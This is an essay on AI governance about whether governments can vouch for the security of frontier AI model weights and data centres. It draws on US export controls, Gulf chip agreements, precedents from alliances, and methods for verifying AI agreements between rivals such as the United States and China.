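The United States has already tried to decide which countries it would trust with advanced AI. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, were to have nearly unrestricted access to American AI chips. China and other countries under US arms embargoes were to have almost none. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, counted more than 120 countries in the middle tier, which faced limits on the computing power they could buy. They included NATO members such as Poland and Portugal.

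The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. BIS told cloud companies to treat a request for help training one as a warning sign if the customer was headquartered outside the top tier.

For the top tier, access depended mainly on where a company was located and headquartered, rather than on an inspection. Data centres elsewhere could apply to become approved buyers. They would have had to meet baseline security obligations from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. As with NATO's partners, countries that Washington trusted less would have faced more checks.

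None of this was properly tested, because BIS announced days before the compliance deadline that it would not enforce the rule. The deadline was 15 May 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Industry and American allies had protested against the rule.

BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including the tiers and the control on weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes what replaced it. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or an embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Exporters also need a licence to send the chips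 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. An American company in Singapore is exempt from the licence requirement because of its nationality, provided the exporter reports the transaction. Singapore's government does not have to vouch for anything.

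These reversals are a reason to use a treaty or an annex with a notice period. A British policy built on the 2025 tiers would have lost its basis within four months.

### The assurances behind Gulf data centres

Recent agreements in the Gulf are a closer precedent for a government vouching for AI sites. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the Emirati company that is now building the Abu Dhabi data centre for OpenAI. The two companies signed an assurance agreement on security and responsible use, developed with the American and Emirati governments. In May 2025 the Emirati government promised Washington that it would bring its national security rules closer to American ones and prevent the diversion of American technology. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, on condition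 that they met security and reporting requirements.

Unlike the London case, these arrangements give Washington a way to enforce the promises. The Gulf companies want more chips every year, so Washington can respond to a broken promise by stopping the next shipment. The arrangements' weakness as a precedent is that most of their terms are secret. The public descriptions mainly concern keeping chips and computing power away from China, and do not establish whether Emirati officials inspect the sites or how far the promises protect an American developer's weights.

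### Do governments have the staff to judge AI security?

Countries would not need many inspectors. Suppose a team of eight specialists inspects each site once a year, each inspection takes six weeks, and each team can spend 44 weeks a year on inspections. One team could then inspect seven sites a year, enough for five sites in Britain. The United States would need nine teams, or 72 people, to cover 60 sites.

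Finding those people would be harder, because they would have to understand AI chips, encryption and data centre networks well enough to argue with the developer's own engineers, and developers pay far more than governments do. The Pentagon could not find enough assessors even for its 110 requirements, which are much simpler.

Britain has much of the expertise, but it is split between separate bodies. Its AI Security Institute tests models, its National Cyber Security Centre knows how states break into networks, and its national security authority deals with allies. Someone would have to combine their judgements into one sheet and take responsibility for it. A smaller ally with one or two data centres might do better to borrow a team from a partner, or share one as NATO members share the NATO Office of Security.

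### Proposals for an alliance, and objections to them

The best-known proposals go well beyond vouching. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that democracies should develop superintelligence together, and compared this to Britain and the United States' wartime agreement to pool their work on the atomic bomb. That same year, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, keep a lead in AI and offer the benefits to countries that joined. Both plans would require members to trust each other's security, but neither specifies who would inspect a site or what one government would tell another.

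The physicist Max Tegmark objected that the coalition Amodei proposed would speed up a race to build systems nobody knows how to control. That objection is weaker against an agreement limited to security, which could even slow a race by making a rival's work harder to steal. But a security assurance could make governments too comfortable with a dangerous model, since a well-guarded model can still do harm.

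Most frontier developers are also American, so an agreement would give Britain a view of many important sites in the United States and Washington a view of only a few in Britain. The Pentagon has refused to recognise allies' cyber certificates even where the exchange would be more balanced. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to secure American AI, which Washington could pursue without giving any ally a say.

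The US government's best reason to agree is that American developers already keep copies of their models in allied countries. It has no right to inspect a data centre in Ireland or Japan, where a thief could steal the same weights as in Texas. The first assurances might therefore be more useful for American models abroad than for British models in London.

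## How much depends on being allies, and could rivals use the same arrangement?

In defence work, the state with the most to lose from a leak usually owns the secret and can refuse to share it. If Norway doubts Germany's assurance about the shipyard, it can withhold its sonar drawings. Japan cannot withhold an American developer's model weights, because it does not own them. An alliance would make it easier for Japan to believe an American assurance about the weights, but would not give Japan the power to withhold them. A rival state would also lack that power, and would have little of the trust that exists between allies.

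### Norway can refuse, but Japan cannot

Norway gains by sharing the drawings if the benefit exceeds the chance of a leak times the loss a leak would cause. Suppose, in invented units, that the repair is worth 10 to Norway and a leak would harm it by 200. Norway should then share only if the chance of a leak is below 10/200, or 5%.

If an unvetted yard had an 8% chance of leaking the drawings, the expected loss would be 16, and Norway would refuse. If German vetting and inspections cut the chance to 3%, the expected loss would be 6, and Norway would gain 4 overall, so it would agree. Norway could also send only the drawings of one faulty part. If that repair were worth 6 and the loss from a leak were 40, Norway could accept a leak risk of up to 15%.

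Suppose thieves could use a Californian developer's model to do damage worth 200 to Japan. With an 8% chance of theft, Japan faces an expected loss of 16 whatever it decides, because the developer already has the weights. If American officials vouch for the developer and persuade Japan that the chance is 3%, Japanese officials will worry less, but the weights will be no safer. The assurance could help Japan decide how urgently to strengthen its power grid, but it lowers the risk of theft only if American officials made the developer improve its security before vouching for it.

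The United States also has little reason to count Japan's losses in full. Suppose better security would cost 12 and cut the chance of theft by 5 percentage points, and a theft would cost each country 200. Each country would save 10 on average, so the United States would not pay 12 alone, even though together they would save 20. Japan could offer to pay 3 of the 12, and both would gain. But Japanese voters might object to paying for a rich American company's security.

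Nobody can estimate the chance of model weights being stolen well, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.

### What could Japan withhold instead?

Allies control important parts of the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals. China showed that withholding supplies can get Washington's attention when it restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments were still negotiating over shipments in September 2026.

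Japan would find this harder, because it depends on the United States for its defence. Cutting off chemicals would also hurt chip makers and their customers everywhere, including in Japan, and would do nothing about weights that already exist. Few governments would accept that harm over one developer's weak network.

The United States can use chips as leverage much more easily, since other countries' developers want American ones. It can also make inspections a condition of sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that American officials or accredited auditors check data centres abroad by video, which would cost less than a visit but be easier to fool. Such a check would confirm where the chips are, but not whether a thief could copy the weights of the models running on them.

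Withholding access to models is also a form of pressure that mainly the United States can use. If the US government thought a data centre in Ireland was insecure, it could stop the developer from sending its next model there, but Ireland could not do the same to a data centre in Texas.

The remaining option is to restrict access to customers. Japan or the European Union could, without Washington's agreement, refuse to let a developer sell a model until it provided evidence that the weights were secure. This is probably the best substitute, because it puts pressure directly on the company. But a developer that left the market would still have its weights, and the country that shut it out would lose a useful model. A government that wants the model therefore cannot easily threaten to ban it. The European Commission, for example, was asking Anthropic for access to Mythos in July 2026, according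 to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

### What an alliance adds

Germany has reasons to be honest with Norway apart from the text of their agreement. Both countries fear Russia, so German sailors would also be in danger if Russia learned how allied submarines detect ships. Germany expects to work with Norway for decades and could lose many later contracts if it lied about one shipyard. The two countries' intelligence services also share warnings. If Norwegian officers found the drawings in Russian hands, they would know of the leak even if the yard had not noticed it.

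Germany would gain little by lying. It might want to protect the yard's jobs or avoid embarrassment, but the damage to its own navy would far outweigh these motives. Countries can have such incentives without a formal alliance, as India's security agreements with the United States show, but allies are more likely to have all of them.

Allies that vouched for AI developers would keep some of these advantages. Britain and the United States both fear Chinese and Russian hackers, and they share a great deal of intelligence. But the governments would have a stronger motive to lie. Admitting that an American developer was easy to steal from could attract thieves, alarm the company's investors and give foreign regulators a reason to act. American officials would also have to admit weaknesses in an industry they want other countries to buy from.

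### When partners fall out

Japan and South Korea are both allied with the United States but not with each other. In 2016 they signed a security-of-information agreement that let them exchange military secrets directly, especially about North Korea. Two years later, South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during Japan's colonial rule. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of three chemicals that South Korean chip makers needed, and in August South Korea gave notice that it would let the agreement lapse.

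The agreement required 90 days' notice of withdrawal, so it would remain in force until November. American officials used the time to press South Korea to stay. Hours before the agreement would have expired, the South Korean government suspended its decision to withdraw, and in 2023 it fully restored the agreement. South Korea had been using the agreement as leverage in a quarrel with Japan about history and trade. The dispute had not begun with a leak, and North Korea was as much a threat to both countries as before.

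Turkey was removed from the F-35 programme that same year because it bought the Russian S-400 air defence system. That decision had more to do with security, but not with how Turkish companies guarded secrets. Those companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts, and a Turkish factory could have passed every inspection and still lost its work.

The Pentagon also expected the removal to cost it $500 million to $600 million, the price of moving the work elsewhere, and it kept buying Turkish parts in the meantime. A state that withholds secrets from a partner may have to pay heavily to replace what the partner supplied.

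### Washington restricts its own allies

The United States treated its allies no better than its rivals when it restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. The licence requirement applied to British officials as much as to Chinese ones, and it led Anthropic to cut off all its customers. The restrictions reportedly reached the other members of the Five Eyes and Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release.

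An American official told Axios that another company claimed to have got round a model's safeguards, and that the government wanted the models locked down until it had strengthened its own systems (*Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details. It said it had reviewed a demonstration and found only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

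On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to take steps against misuse and had trained a filter that blocked the reported workaround more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department can restrict access again. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July the administration was also deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House described participation as voluntary.

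The next dispute was about Britain's role in testing. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. An official said Washington wanted to secure American systems first "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

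By 12 October the US government had reversed its position. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for the change and was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. But he also warned that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. The American framework for reviewing models was still unpublished the next day, so outsiders could not tell whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

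Neither episode was about the security of weights, and both ended within weeks. Being an ally also seems to have helped, since a Chinese minister could hardly have lobbied for early access, but Britain had no treaty to invoke. In 2019, South Korea had to give 90 days' notice before withdrawing, which gave diplomats time to persuade it to stay. Anthropic, by contrast, received the June order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and cut off its customers that night. An agreement on AI would be more useful if it required similar notice before either side withdrew.

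### Would Washington believe a Chinese assurance?

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced plans for a "protocol" on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, according to Brookings, an American think tank. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. In the public parts of these agreements, neither government vouches for its developers.

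Suppose China sent Washington a clearance assurance for a developer in Hangzhou that had trained a powerful model and kept the weights private, and American officials initially put the chance that the site was secure at 50%. If an honest ally had inspected the site instead, and its inspectors passed 95% of secure sites and 10% of insecure ones, a pass would raise that chance to 95/(95 + 10), or about 90%. If China would vouch for the site whether or not it was secure, its assurance would leave the chance at 50%.

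The choice of national authority would add to the problem, because the officials who best understand how states break into networks often work for agencies that do it themselves, such as the US National Security Agency and China's Ministry of State Security. The most useful entries in the British assurance for the London site were the known weaknesses and the number of people who could copy the weights. A rival's intelligence agency could use both to plan a theft, so China and the United States would each leave them out. The assurance would then contain only a name, a security level and a date.

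An incident report is easier to believe, at least when a country is admitting a loss. China would have little reason to invent an embarrassing theft, except perhaps to disguise a deliberate transfer of the weights to a friendly state. But if China reported nothing, the United States could not conclude that nothing had happened. The same would be true for China when it relied on American reports.

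Rivals have also accepted inspections. Under the 1987 treaty that banned the superpowers' medium-range land-based missiles, experts used radiation detectors to tell missile types apart by their neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that each side could check such physical measurements for itself, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes in advance.

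Security is especially awkward to inspect because an inspector who studies how a developer guards its weights learns how to steal them. An inspector who measures a missile, by contrast, cannot leave with a copy of it. If China let American specialists attack the Hangzhou site as a test, it would be training the people it most needed to keep out. As with allies, a clean result would not rule out an earlier theft.

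### What researchers put in place of trust

Recent studies of AI agreements between rivals propose replacing a government's word with evidence the other side can check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of such evidence, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. The table adds physical inspection, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates as usable now.

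| Method | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| features built into AI chips | record what each chip runs | a state may not trust the chip's maker |
| taps on a data centre's network | compare the data that chips exchange with the declared work | nobody has fully tested suitable devices |
| sensors | compare power use, for example, with the declared work | several technical problems are unsolved |
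| whistleblower programmes | encourage staff to report violations | depends on how loyal the staff are to those responsible |
| interviews with staff | look for inconsistent accounts | people may lie successfully |
| national intelligence | let each state spy on the other's compliance | third parties cannot easily check the findings |
| physical inspection | examine buildings and equipment | takes a lot of labour and is not continuous |

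*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, differs from an alliance in its use of intelligence. It relies on its members to spy on each other, which the Five Eyes generally avoid doing.

Network monitoring may be the most relevant of these methods to theft. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The devices would compute a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data is changed. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and demand the data behind it, which a separate facility would check without revealing it. The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. It could make it much harder to send weights out secretly by cable, but no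 harder to carry them out on a disk.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance that auditors could give about a developer, including about its protection against theft. At the second level, auditors collect their own evidence over several months but assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, which resembles the trust between allies. The fourth level is meant to hold up against well-funded cheating, and the paper suggests it for checking cooperation between the United States and China. It would require unannounced inspections, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers and destroying sample chips to look for tampering.

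Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimated that a second-level audit might cost $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a frontier developer. Readiness is the greater obstacle. In January 2026, they judged the fourth level infeasible but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

Even if the verification methods were ready, they would mostly address a different problem from keeping model weights secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers rules on how states build and use AI, such as a ban on releasing untested models, and leaves the general cyber security of companies largely outside its scope. Under such rules, each state worries that the other will cheat, whereas in guarding weights it worries that the other will steal them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements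 About AI Development* calls for security that another party can verify, with the weights confined to a few data centres, but warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to achieve.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI and finds that rivals can sustain it only if each gains at least as much from the pause as it loses through the monitoring needed to deter cheating. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier faster, leaving less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains possible until month 18.9, though this figure depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. Allies' security agreements can last for decades partly because they need much less monitoring.

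### Where rivals could still help each other

The best argument for limited cooperation is that each rival already wants to protect its own weights. China wants to keep American spies out of the Hangzhou site with or without an American treaty. Washington can therefore believe that China is trying to guard the weights, even if it cannot trust a particular assurance about how well they are guarded.

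Both countries also have reason to fear thieves who work for neither government. If criminals stole a model that was good at hacking banks, they could use it in Shanghai as easily as in New York. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) found concern about the theft of model weights in documents from both countries, including a report by the Chinese company Tencent and a now-revoked order by President Biden.

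The United States and Russia once cooperated in a similar way. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for fences, detectors and better records at Russian nuclear sites, because neither government wanted terrorists to obtain nuclear material. American specialists visited many of the sites. The precedent is imperfect, since Russia needed the money and relations were unusually good at first. Most of the work ended in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea.

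China and the United States could begin with a more limited arrangement. Each could name an office staffed day and night and promise to report a suspected model theft within 24 hours. The report would describe what the stolen model can do, but not how the thief got in. The incident channel agreed in September could carry such reports.

Rivals could also exchange general advice on security, but each would then be helping to keep out its own spies. American agencies may prefer Chinese developers to remain easy to break into. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their models, so criminals often don't need to steal them. Nextgov reported in July 2026 that such models were beginning to show cyber abilities similar to those of the leading American ones. A protocol to keep powerful models from criminals would also have to deal with what developers choose to publish, which no system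 of clearances covers.
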